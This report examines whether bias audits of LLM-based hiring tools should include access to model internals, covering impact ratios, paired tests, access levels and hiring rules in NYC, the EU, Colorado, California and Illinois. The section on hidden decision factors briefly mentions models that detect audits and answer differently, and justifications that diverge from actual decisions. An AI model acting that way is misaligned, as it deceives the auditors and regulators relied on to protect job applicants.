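# Whether regulated hiring audits should require access to model internals

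## How a hiring model is audited and what auditors can be shown

Many employers use hiring tools, which are software that scores, ranks, classifies or rejects job applicants, or substantially assists a person in doing so. These tools can disadvantage people because of their sex, race or another legally protected attribute, so several jurisdictions regulate them. New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent bias audit. An auditor can do this without looking inside the software, by counting who got through and who did not. But many newer tools run on a large language model that neither the employer nor the tool's seller trained, and such a model can respond to résumé details that nobody listed as criteria. People now disagree about how much of the model an auditor should see.

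### The path of one application

When someone applies to a company that uses Talent Matching, a feature of Greenhouse's recruiting software, three firms are involved in what happens next. The employer uses the hiring tool, the vendor (Greenhouse) sells it, and the provider trained the general-purpose model underneath it, which is a large language model built for many tasks. Greenhouse names OpenAI as the provider for Talent Matching in its list of AI features.

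The hiring team first draws up a "calibration", a weighted list of skills, experience, job titles and (optionally) industry. Greenhouse says its software blocks protected attributes such as gender from the list and warns the recruiter when a skill could act as a proxy for one. The software then compares each résumé with the list and rates the applicant Strong, Good, Partial or Limited. The recruiter sees the rating and the reasons for it, and decides whom to advance. Greenhouse stresses that the tool never advances or rejects anyone by itself. But a recruiter with a thousand applications probably reads the Strong ones first, and some tools make that easy. Ashby's *AI-Assisted Application Review*, the guide to a similar product, explains how to sort applicants by the percentage of criteria they meet.

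Vendors divide the work between model and code in different ways. In Ashby's tool, the employer writes an instruction for each criterion, and the model returns "meets", "does not meet" or "undecided". PageUp's *AI Transparency Statement* describes a narrower role for the language model, which only picks out skills from the job description and the résumé, while ordinary code computes the match score. An auditor could read that code line by line, but the model would still matter, because if it missed skills more often on some people's résumés than on others', the error would carry into their match scores.

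Each firm ends up with a different part of the record.

| Step | Who acts | Who can hold the record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Set criteria and weights | Employer | Employer and vendor |
| Combine résumé and criteria into a prompt, the written instruction for the model | Vendor | Vendor: prompt, code, request logs |
| Compute an answer | Provider | Provider: the model itself and its training data |
| Show a category with reasons | Vendor | Vendor and employer |
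| Advance or reject | Employer | Employer: the decision and any override of the score |

The middle row is the hardest for an auditor. Greenhouse lists OpenAI as the company that hosts its language models, so the computation happens on OpenAI's side. Pinpoint, another vendor, sends its requests straight to OpenAI's public commercial models and has no private instance. A vendor can keep a log of what went in and came out. Mercu's *Use of artificial intelligence* describes a log containing the prompt, the answer, the time, and the model's name and settings. Greenhouse's *Operational readiness guide* leaves each employer to decide whether, and for how long, to keep the criteria history, match scores and overrides.

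### Counting outcomes and testing pairs

The simplest audit needs only results. A group's selection rate is the number of its members who pass a step divided by the number who reached it. Groves (2024), in *Code & conduct*, counts every step before the final hiring decision as selection too. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If 80 of 200 men and 60 of 200 women advance, the rates are 0.40 and 0.30, and the women's ratio is

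$$\frac{60/200}{80/200} = \frac{0.30}{0.40} = 0.75.$$

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues explain in *Auditing the Audits* that when a tool gives scores without a cutoff, New York's auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample.

Whether a ratio of 0.75 is bad depends on a convention called the four-fifths rule, set out in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024). Under this rule, US enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The ratio in the example is below that threshold, but four more successes among the women would have brought it to exactly 0.80. The ratio also doesn't account for sample size. If 8 of 20 men and 6 of 20 women succeed, the ratio is still 0.75, but chance could easily produce that result. Gerchick and colleagues note that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal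 agency that enforces many workplace civil rights laws, has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb".

The EEOC now wants to drop the guidelines that contain the 0.8 benchmark. Its agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. Auditors could keep using the benchmark even if the guidelines are withdrawn.

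Warden AI's *Greenhouse Talent Matching NYC LL 144 Audit Report* (2026) applies this method to the tool described above. The auditor counted Good and Strong matches as selected and the other two categories as not selected. Across 16,214 samples, the selection rate was 36.00% for women and 35.80% for men, which gives men a ratio of 0.99. The lowest ratio for any combination of sex and race was 0.84, for Asian men. Because historical data with enough demographic detail did not exist, Warden AI tested the tool on its own collection of real résumés, paired with job criteria from the same occupations, instead of those of actual applicants. The figures cover only the labels the tool gave those résumés, not what recruiters later do with the labels. Warden AI warns that they do not predict outcomes for any specific employer.

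Audits that use real applications can have gaps in their data. FairNow's *Bias Audit for Ashby's Criteria Evaluation Model* (2024) covers 123,610 judgments, each about one applicant and one criterion, from applications for jobs at Ashby. Ashby scored some of these applications after the fact. The applicant's race was unknown for 19,534 of the judgments. FairNow also left out the judgments that the model had marked "uncertain", 11.4% of the total.

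Selection rates also don't show why a gap exists. The men in the sample may have had more experience, for example. A paired test controls for such differences by submitting two applications that differ in one attribute and comparing the decisions. The method comes from studies of human employers. In the best-known American study, from 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés, randomly assigned them names common among either white or Black Americans, and compared how often employers called back. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) cites the study as evidence of discrimination in US screening.

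An employer would get suspicious if the same résumé arrived twice under two names, so researchers who test employers this way compare averages over many different résumés. An auditor testing software can submit the same résumé as often as needed. Greenhouse's *Talent Matching, bias audits and transparency* describes a test like this, in which Warden AI examines how names, gendered words or hobbies affect the tool. The New York report of July 2026 lists only the comparison of selection rates.

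An audit's findings also depend on what the auditor records. When Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, one model's mean score for it fell from 72.0 to 59.5, but the model still shortlisted the résumé every time the researchers asked for a yes or no. An auditor who recorded only the yes-or-no answers would have concluded that the qualifications made no difference.

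### What there is to see inside a model

A language model is a very long calculation. It turns the words of a prompt into numbers, transforms those numbers in many successive layers, and converts the last of them into probabilities for the next word of the answer. A toy version with two inputs has all the parts that matter here. Let $x_1$ be an applicant's years of experience, and let $x_2$ be 1 if the résumé mentions a women's chess club and 0 if it does not:

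$$h = 0.5\,x_1 - x_2, \qquad \text{score} = 50 + 10\,h.$$

The fixed numbers (0.5, −1, 50 and 10) are the weights. Training sets them, and they stay the same for every applicant. The intermediate value $h$ is an activation, a number the model computes between reading an input and producing an output. It differs from one application to the next. With four years of experience, $h$ is 1 and the score is 60 if the application includes the chess club, but $h$ is 2 and the score is 70 if it doesn't.

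A gradient measures how much the output changes when an earlier number rises slightly. In the toy model, the gradient of the score with respect to $x_2$ is −10, so an auditor who can compute it can find the chess club penalty from a single résumé.

A model's internals are its weights, activations and gradients. In a real model these are hard to interpret, because there are billions of weights, no activation comes with a label such as "women's club", and a gradient is accurate only for small changes around one particular input. Activations are also lost after each answer unless someone saves them, so an auditor examining a rejection from last year would normally have to rerun the application on the same version of the model. An auditor who has the weights has everything that determines the model's answer, but still has to work out what it means.

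### Levels of access

Auditors can be given partial access to a hiring model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes black-box access (queries only), grey-box access (some internal information), white-box access (full access, including the ability to retrain the model) and "outside-the-box" access (information about how developers built and deployed the system). For hiring, it helps to add a more basic level, at which the auditor can see past decisions but cannot query the model.

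| Access | What the auditor gets | Example of its use in a hiring audit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Past results | Decisions already made, with applicants' sex and race where known | Impact ratios |
| Queries | Answers to applications that the auditor designs | Paired tests |
| Partial internals | Some inner numbers, such as certain activations or the probability of each possible answer | Detecting that a name moved an applicant closer to rejection without changing the label |
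| Full internals | Weights, activations and gradients | Tracing what raised or lowered a score, or altering it inside the model and watching the result |
| Documentation | Training data, code, design records, prompts, the developer's own test results | Finding an improper criterion in the vendor's prompt |

An audit that stays within the first two rows is an output-only audit. One that reads or alters model internals is an internal-access audit, and the auditor can do it without a copy of the model. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box access", in which outsiders can run any computation on a model but cannot copy its weights. This could matter a good deal in hiring, because the weights usually belong to a company that is neither the employer nor the vendor.

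An auditor can have documentation alongside any other kind of access, so it doesn't rank above them. Different firms hold different parts of it. The vendor has the prompt, and only the provider of the general-purpose model has that model's training data.

### Factors that stay out of sight

The case for deeper access rests largely on attributes that change a model's decisions but are missing from its stated reasons or don't show up in the tests auditors run. Such an attribute can be called a suppressed decision factor. This suppression can happen in three different ways.

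The model may omit the factor from the explanation it writes with its decision. For example, it might attribute a low score to limited experience, then score the same résumé higher under another name. Roy and colleagues found that models' decisions and justifications often diverge. The researchers could only check the justifications against the résumé and the screening rules, which does not establish what the model computed. But because such a factor affects outputs, a paired test on the right attribute should expose it even if the explanation omits it.

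An audit can also miss a factor because auditors combine the wrong results or test in the wrong places. Suppose a tool advances 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women for warehouse jobs, and the reverse for office jobs. Overall, it advances 100 of 200 in each group, so the impact ratio is 1.00, but within each type of job the ratio is 0.67. HRD's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* reports on a Stanford study of 4 million applications, which found that a tool can pass in aggregate and still screen out Black and Asian candidates for specific roles. eWeek's *Stanford Study* reports that about one position in ten had adverse impact for Black applicants, based on data from 156 employers through December 2022. Auditors can find these gaps by breaking down results by position, without access to model internals.

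Untested settings are harder to audit, because someone has to think of them first. Roy and colleagues compared surnames associated with India's protected castes and tribes with other surnames and found no statistically significant effect overall. But when a résumé for an IT job lacked two required qualifications, one model scored it 55 under the name "Pooja Nadar" and 78 under "Pooja Duraisamy". It scored the complete résumé 85 under both names. The researchers picked out such cases afterwards, and some ran in the opposite direction, so the gap may be little more than noise. It could also be a real effect that appears only for weaker candidates in one occupation.

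A flaw may also be hidden from auditors on purpose. Casper and colleagues point out that developers who know what the tests contain can change a model's outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. A model might also learn to detect an audit and answer differently during it. More test résumés of the same kind would not help much then, because the answers the auditor collects would no longer represent the answers applicants get.

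### Three views of what auditors need

People who want fair hiring tools disagree about whether regulators should require hiring audits to include access to model internals. Some think auditors should judge a tool by its results, because unequal results harm applicants whatever computation produced them. Others think today's counts of outcomes are too crude, but that auditors can find what matters from outside the model with well-designed queries, finer breakdowns and access to documentation. Casper and colleagues, and others who favour internal access, answer that no set of queries can cover every application a model will process, and that a high level of scrutiny requires examining the model's internals.

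## What current hiring rules let an auditor see

Of the hiring rules in New York City, the European Union, Colorado, California and Illinois, only New York City's require an employer to use an outside auditor, and that auditor works from counts of results. The other four places impose duties that people sometimes loosely call audits, but a company can meet them all without an outsider testing its tool. These are duties to assess the tool, which the company can do itself, to tell applicants that the tool is in use, and to keep records that someone may ask for later.

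### New York City

New York City Council's *NYC Local Law 144* (2021) bars employers and employment agencies from screening candidates with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The law applies to tools that produce a simple output, such as a score or recommendation, and "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defined that phrase narrowly in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). An employer needs an audit only if it relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. An employer that weighs the score equally with an interview doesn't need one. So whether a tool like Greenhouse's needs an audit depends on how recruiters use its label, which an outsider can't easily check.

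The law covers screening at every stage, but not searching a résumé bank or inviting people to apply. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), explains that people found this way haven't yet applied for a specific position.

The auditor must be capable of "objective and impartial judgment". Anyone who helped develop, distribute or use the tool can't audit it, nor can anyone who has a job at the vendor or employer, or a material financial interest in either. The city doesn't approve auditors or keep a list of them. A vendor may arrange the audit and collect the data for it, and several employers may rely on the same audit. But if no audit exists, only the employer has broken the law.

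The auditor has to calculate impact ratios for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. In the department's first worked example, which uses a vendor's records from several employers, 667 of 1,390 men and 555 of 1,181 women advanced, giving women a ratio of 0.979. Of the fourteen combinations of sex and race, only Native American or Alaska Native women have a ratio below 0.8. Seven of the 17 women in that group advanced, for a ratio of 0.789, and one more success would have raised it to 0.90. The auditor could also have left that ratio out, because the rule permits this for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, provided the summary gives the reason and still includes the group's size and selection rate.

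In the second example, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and Asian women score above the median a third as often as Hispanic men, a ratio of 0.33. The department describes its calculations under Local Law 144 as consistent with the federal guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule, but it didn't adopt 0.8 or any other pass mark. Its guidance confirms that the law doesn't require an employer to take any specific action, whatever the audit finds, although federal, state and city discrimination laws still apply.

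Auditors must normally use historical data, meaning records of the tool's use on real applicants or employees. An employer may rely on other employers' records if it has contributed its own or has never used the tool before. Those employers may have been hiring for different kinds of jobs, and the auditor doesn't have to break the results down by position, so a gap favoring one group in one job can cancel out a gap favoring another group in a different job. An employer may also limit the data to one region or period, but the audit should then explain why.

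If there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor can use test data instead, as Warden AI did for Greenhouse. The department hasn't defined statistical significance, and its only requirement for test data is an explanation of where they came from and why the auditor needed them. Auditors may not guess applicants' race or sex from their names or use software to infer it. This prevents errors from wrong guesses, but it also means that an employer that never asks applicants for this information may end up with an audit based on test data.

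Neither the law nor the rule entitles the auditor to any particular material. The required calculations are a minimum, so an auditor may also run paired tests, read the vendor's prompt or examine activations, but only if someone chooses to provide the necessary access. The auditor has some leverage because the employer can't lawfully use the tool without an audit, but most of that leverage is gone once the auditor has enough data to calculate the ratios. The auditor has little leverage over the provider of the general-purpose model, because neither text gives that company a role.

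The texts also leave unclear whether an audit still applies if the provider replaces the model partway through the year. An employer could argue that the earlier audit still covers the tool because the product is the same, while an auditor might reasonably respond that the new model makes it a different tool.

**What the public sees.** Before using the tool, the employer must publish the date of the latest audit and a summary of its results. The summary must include the source of the data, the number of people of unknown sex or race, and the size, rate and ratio for each group. The employer must also publish the date it began using the tool, and keep all this online for at least six months after last using it. The required information doesn't include the name or version of the underlying model.

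Employers must also give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice of the tool and of the "job qualifications and characteristics" it will use. Candidates can ask in writing what data the tool collects, where the data come from and how long the employer keeps them. This is useful, but the employer writes the list of characteristics, so the notice won't mention anything the model penalises without the employer's knowledge.

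A first violation carries a fine of up to $500, and each later one carries a fine of $500 to $1,500. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, so using an unaudited tool for 30 days could lead to fines of up to $44,000, plus any fines for missing notices. These fines apply only to failures to audit, publish or notify. The department refers claims of discrimination to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

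### The European Union

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689), adopted in 2024, covers much more of how a tool works, but it leaves routine testing to the company that sells the tool. Annex III classifies software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. The act calls whoever puts such a system on the market the "provider", which for a hiring tool is usually the vendor.

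Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, the vendor of a hiring tool checks its own quality management and technical documentation against the act's requirements, and no outside body takes part in this conformity assessment. The vendor has to examine its training and testing data for possible biases. Its documentation must include test reports and the metrics it used to measure potentially discriminatory impacts. The act doesn't prescribe an impact ratio or a threshold, so two vendors could measure bias differently and both comply. The public can see an entry in an EU database that describes the tool and its purpose but doesn't include the test results.

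The act requires an outside assessor, called a notified body, to check some biometric systems. These bodies are often private companies. Annex VII lets them see the trained model, including its parameters (the weights), if all other reasonable ways of checking the system have proved insufficient. Hiring tools don't go to notified bodies, so their auditors can't use this power. But its existence weakens the objection that no regulator could write such a clause.

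**Powers of public authorities.** National market surveillance authorities, the public bodies that enforce product rules, have the strongest powers of access to hiring tools. Article 74 entitles them to full access to the vendor's documentation and to its training, validation and testing data, remotely where appropriate. They can also obtain source code, but only if they need it to judge whether the tool complies and have either exhausted the checks they can make with data and documentation or found those checks insufficient. Article 77 lets bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality agencies, ask for documentation. If that isn't enough, they can ask the market surveillance authority to organise technical tests of the tool.

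Article 74 mentions source code but not weights or activations. This matters for a language model because the code that runs it is fairly generic, and nearly everything specific to how it reads a résumé is in the weights. A regulator might argue that "source code" should include the weights, or that its general powers to inspect products cover them, but the text doesn't settle the point.

A vendor also can't hand over information it doesn't have, and the act addresses this in two places. Article 25 requires the vendor and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the vendor needs to comply. If a national authority can't finish investigating a tool because it can't get information about the underlying general-purpose model, Article 75 lets it ask the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models, to enforce access to that information.

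Under Articles 91 and 92, the AI Office can demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model. It can also evaluate the model directly, through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. This is the closest that any of these laws comes to an internal-access audit of the model underlying a hiring tool. But the evaluations are meant to check whether providers meet their own duties under the act, or to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models. A hiring tool's bias against women would not obviously justify an evaluation on either ground. The experts would also work for the Commission, so these powers would not give access to an auditor hired by an employer.

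Employers have lighter duties than vendors. They must keep any of the tool's logs they control for at least six months, tell applicants about the tool, and explain on request what part it played in a decision that significantly affected someone. A vendor that breaches the high-risk rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to providers of general-purpose models.

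The duties for hiring tools were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. In May 2026 EU bodies reached a political agreement to delay the act, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026).

### Colorado

Colorado's 2024 AI act would have required annual impact assessments and reasonable care from companies that built or used high-risk systems. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that the state scrapped the act before it took effect and dropped both requirements. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027. It requires documentation, notices, records and human review, but not bias testing.

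Colorado's act covers more tools than New York's law. A tool counts if its output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) describes rules the attorney general adopted on November 19 that make this easier to establish. If a tool scores a candidate and the employer looks at the score before or while deciding, the state presumes that the score mattered. The employer can rebut this with evidence that the person deciding independently reviewed other substantial information, with enough time and authority to do so. If a recruiter gives a match score and an interview equal weight, the tool would fall outside New York's law but would be presumed to fall under Colorado's.

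The vendor must give the employer a statement of the tool's intended uses, known harmful uses and known limitations, and of the categories of data used to train it, as far as the vendor knows them. It must also provide instructions for using and monitoring the tool. The employer must also receive notice of material updates, which the act defines to include changes to model parameters that are likely to affect the outputs. This fills part of the gap in New York's rule, since an employer should at least learn that the model has changed.

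Vendors and employers must keep records for three years. A vendor's records include version identifiers and changelogs, so a later investigator could identify which version of a tool rejected someone. The investigator would need that version to rerun the application, but the act doesn't require the provider to preserve it.

All this provides only fairly general documentation. A description of training data by category, for instance, wouldn't let an auditor search the data for biased examples. The documents also go to the employer, and the act doesn't mention an auditor who could ask for them.

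Colorado's act is unusual in mentioning model weights, and it does so to protect them from required disclosure. A rejected applicant can ask for human review of the decision, which the employer must offer as far as commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have enough information to understand the principal factors behind the tool's output, "without requiring disclosure of proprietary source code, model weights, or other trade secrets". The clause doesn't forbid a company from sharing its weights, and it covers the review of one decision, not an audit of the model. Still, it rests on the assumption that a person can learn the principal factors without seeing inside the model. Whether that is true of language models is one of the main disagreements between supporters and opponents of internal access.

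The Colorado Department of Law's August 2026 draft of its *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would have required employers to send rejected applicants a notice naming the specific reasons, including any inferences. In one example, a tool infers an applicant's socioeconomic status from employment history and location, and the employer has to disclose this. The employer can do so only if it knows the tool made that inference. The draft suggested that vendors give instructions, "as appropriate", for finding the primary factors behind an output. If those instructions only tell the employer to read the model's stated reasoning, the notice will omit whatever that reasoning omits.

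**Tools built on someone else's model.** Under the same draft, a company that builds a hiring tool on another firm's general-purpose language model would have to obtain that firm's documentation, "to the extent possible", and pass it on to customers. A firm that withheld trade secrets would have to cite its legal authority for doing so and still meet its documentation duty without revealing them.

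The employer may not receive much of this documentation, though. The act imposes documentation duties on a company only if its technology was marketed, configured, contracted or licensed (among other things) to influence consequential decisions such as hiring. It also exempts the maker of a component if another firm built the component into a hiring tool without the maker's actual knowledge. A provider that sells access to a general-purpose model and never presents it as a hiring product could plausibly argue that it has no duties under the act. The vendor would then have little to pass on about the model, and the employer would mainly receive documents about the vendor's prompt and code. A provider that contracts with a vendor specifically for hiring would find that argument harder to make.

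Only the attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation first, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. The attorney general can skip this step if the violation was knowing or repeated. The act gives applicants no new right to sue, but leaves their rights under discrimination law intact. The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need an additional 0.4 of a full-time employee. It seems unlikely that anyone expected this added staff time to cover examining models.

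It is also unclear when enforcement will start. The AI company xAI sued over the earlier act in April 2026, and Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that enforcement is suspended. Staney adds that a court order keeps it on hold until two weeks after the judge's decision, and that the adopted rules were not yet final in early December. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) raises the possibility that the lawsuit will delay the act itself.

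### California and Illinois

California has two sets of rules. The first comes from its Civil Rights Council and was set to take effect on October 1, 2025. The law firm Seyfarth says these rules mainly clarify that existing employment discrimination law applies to automated systems. They cover any computation that makes a decision about an employment benefit or helps a person make one, so a tool can be covered even if a recruiter makes the final decision.

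The employment regulations don't require an audit, but they do require employers to keep the data from their automated systems for four years. They also make an employer's testing for bias, or lack of it, relevant evidence if someone sues. Employers therefore have a reason to commission tests, and they can decide how deep the tests go. The penalty is the result of losing a discrimination case.

The second set comes from the state's privacy law. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, notes that the law's requirements for automated decisions start on January 1, 2027, the same day as Colorado's act, and that they apply only to businesses the law already covers. The technology must also replace or substantially replace human decision-making. Many tools that only rank applicants for a recruiter will therefore not be covered.

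A business within their scope must tell applicants about the technology beforehand and explain on request how the technology reached its output, though the business may withhold trade secrets. It must also conduct its own risk assessment and put it in writing, and the state's privacy agency or attorney general can demand to see that document.

Illinois relies mostly on notice. Since January 2026, its Human Rights Act has barred employers from using AI in ways that have the effect of discriminating against protected groups, or from using zip codes as a stand-in for those groups. Employers must also tell applicants and employees when they use AI in hiring and similar decisions. An older law on video interviews comes closer to requiring an audit. An employer that relies solely on AI analysis of videos to choose whom to interview in person must report the race and ethnicity of those who advance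 and those who don't. The state then checks the figures for racial bias. This resembles New York's counting of outcomes, except that a public agency does the analysis and it covers only race and ethnicity.

### Who can see what

None of these rules gives a private auditor of a hiring tool the right to read or alter model internals. An auditor can get such access by agreement, but for a tool like Greenhouse's, the provider would also have to sign, and it has no duty to do so.

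| Rule | Main duty | Past results | Queries | Documentation | Model internals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York City | Yearly outside audit | Auditor needs them for the ratios, unless test data replace them | Auditor may test, if the employer or vendor cooperates | No right for the auditor | No right for the auditor |
| EU AI Act (2024 text) | Vendor assesses itself | Authorities can use logs and test reports | Authorities can arrange tests | Authorities get full access | Authorities can get source code as a last resort; the AI Office can evaluate general-purpose models |
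| Colorado | Documentation, notice, records | Employer keeps compliance records | No right | Employer gets general descriptions from the vendor | No right; human review doesn't require disclosure of weights |
| California, employment | Records | Employer keeps data for four years | No right, though testing can count as evidence | No right for an auditor | No right |
| California, privacy | Business assesses its own risks | No right for an auditor | No right | State can demand the risk assessment | No right |
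| Illinois | Notice | State gets race and ethnicity figures for some video interviews | No right | No right | No right |

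## The case for judging hiring tools by their results

There is a good argument that auditors don't need the model internals that these rules leave out. If a hiring tool rejects one group far more often than another, and the employer has no good reason for the difference, it has caused harm however the model works. US employment law has followed roughly this principle since 1971, so some of the best support for the argument comes from writing that isn't about AI.

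### Impact and treatment

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans job discrimination on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. An employer can violate it through disparate treatment, which means treating someone worse because of one of these attributes, or through disparate impact, which means using a neutral practice that falls more harshly on one group without enough business justification. The law firm Parsons Behle (2026) gives the example of a requirement to lift 100 pounds, which may exclude more women than men and is illegal unless business necessity justifies it.

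The leading authority on disparate impact is the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in Griggs v. Duke Power Co. The company required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black applicants and employees, and neither was significantly related to job performance. Although the lower courts had found no intentional discrimination, the Supreme Court ruled against the company because it read the Civil Rights Act as directed at the "consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation".

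Congress wrote the disparate-impact doctrine into Title VII in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion hostile to the doctrine, describes how a case now runs. The plaintiff must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact. Neither side has to prove what the employer was thinking or what a test or software was doing internally.

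Disparate treatment depends on the reason for a decision. Teamsters v. United States (1977) is the leading case on claims about an employer's general pattern of hiring. In it, the Supreme Court accepted that statistics, together with evidence such as individual workers' experiences, may be enough to make an employer answer a charge of intentional discrimination. But statistics can only support an inference about the employer's reason.

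An impact ratio can miss disparate treatment. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and on qualifications alone a tool would advance 40 of the men and 50 of the women. If the tool marks women down for being women and advances 40 of each, the ratio is a perfect 1.00, yet ten women are rejected because of their sex. Conversely, a tool that counts only years of unbroken employment might give women a ratio of 0.75 without using their sex.

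To find out whether a model harmed anyone, an auditor has to look at the employer's decisions as well as measurements inside the model. For example, an auditor might find that the model represents an applicant's sex in its activations, and that removing this information moves the applicant's score from 80 to 81. If the employer interviews everyone who scores above 60, the applicant gets an interview either way.

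| Evidence | Disparate impact | Disparate treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Impact ratio | Shows the gap directly | Supports an inference at most |
| Paired test | Doesn't show how real groups of applicants fare | Shows whether changing the attribute changes the decision |
| Internal measurement | Can't show a gap in outcomes, though it may help explain one | May show that the model used the attribute, but not that anyone lost a job over it |
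| Documentation | Can help show whether a criterion relates to the job | Can expose an improper instruction |

Even if the last column shows a clear result, an employer that had no idea its tool penalized women could argue that it never intended to treat them worse. Disparate-impact law doesn't require proof of intent, which is a large part of its appeal for software.

### What counting does well

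The method used for Duke Power's intelligence test in 1971 works as well for a language model. It also works for human recruiters, so an employer can check whether a new tool treats applicants better or worse than the people it replaced. The employer can't make that comparison with an internal measurement. If the provider replaces the model, the employer can compare selection rates before and after without understanding either version.

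Counts of real decisions also remain accurate even if a model does better under audit than in normal use, provided the records are honest and complete. That difference in behavior could distort the results of paired tests and of audits that rely on sample résumés.

Personnel-selection specialists have long evaluated tests without knowing how candidates arrive at their answers. One way to validate a test under the federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures is to show that its scores correlate with important elements of job performance. A vendor could do this by comparing a hiring tool's match scores with the later performance of the people hired. The comparison would be incomplete, because rejected applicants have no performance to measure, but it would address the employer's justification for using the tool more directly than a map of the model's activations would.

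An auditor can also look for a less harmful alternative without access to the model's internals. Suppose one version of a vendor's prompt gives women an impact ratio of 0.75 and another gives 0.92, and both sets of scores predict performance equally well. The second prompt is a strong candidate for the equally effective alternative that the 1991 act describes. To find it, the auditor only needs to be able to run both prompts on the same résumés.

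Simple audits also help regulators. New York City has struggled to enforce even an audit that consists mostly of dividing one number by another. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, published by the personnel-selection consultancy DCI, reports that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection cited limited resources when state auditors criticized its enforcement. A department with limited resources would find it much harder to judge whether someone had interpreted a model's activations correctly.

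Michael Goldfarb, an employment attorney quoted in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026), thinks the law should give employers credit for running independent bias audits and fixing what they find. That is a sensible incentive, but fixing a problem is harder than finding it, because an employer can't tell from a ratio of 0.75 whether to change the criteria, the prompt or the model.

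### The trade-secret objection

An impact ratio reveals almost nothing about how a tool works, while a model's weights reveal nearly everything and let anyone with a copy run the model. US law protects information as a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The weights of a closed commercial model easily qualify. A vendor's prompt may also qualify, so the trade secret objection can apply to documentation too.

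A provider could also challenge a disclosure law under the Constitution as a taking of its trade secrets. In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co. (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, which the government may not take without compensation. But the Court found no taking where a pesticide maker submitted data to get permission to sell its products, knowing the government might disclose it. A legislature could try to rely on this reasoning by making audit access a condition of selling a model for use in hiring.

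This makes secrecy a good argument against giving copies of the weights to hundreds of private auditors. The argument is much weaker if the provider runs the auditor's computations and returns only the results, and it hardly applies to models whose weights anyone can download. Secrecy isn't an absolute bar in litigation either, because federal procedure lets a judge order a company to reveal a trade secret under restrictions, for instance only to named experts who may not share it.

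### The federal retreat

The federal government no longer accepts disparate impact, the main legal theory behind judging hiring tools by their results. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the EEOC and other agencies to give disparate-impact claims lower priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies* (2026). Paretti, of the law firm Littler Mendelson, reported that the EEOC would close almost all pending charges based solely on disparate impact by September 30, 2025. The agency was expected to send letters to the people who had filed those charges, allowing them to sue on their own.

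The EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, then asked the Office of Legal Counsel whether the agency's approach was constitutional. The office answered on June 9, 2026 that it was not. In its view, unequal results matter only as a way to "smoke out" likely intentional discrimination. An employer needs only a rational business purpose for a practice, and aptitude tests and background checks are presumptively related to the job. The plaintiff must prove that the specific practice caused the gap and identify an alternative that works equally well.

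The office also attacked the validation rules in the Uniform Guidelines, counting 34 "essential" documentation requirements for a study that correlates test scores with job performance. The Justice Department said the opinion would help carry out the president's order. In October the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal histories (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*).

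Suppose a tool gives Black applicants an impact ratio of 0.70. Under the traditional reading of the law, a plaintiff who traces the gap to the tool can make the employer justify using it. Under the Justice Department's reading, the employer could probably defend the tool by pointing out that comparing résumés with a job description is a rational way to hire. The plaintiff would then need evidence beyond the ratio that the model relied on race, or on something arbitrary with no plausible connection to the job. The department's reading therefore makes it more important to know what the tool used.

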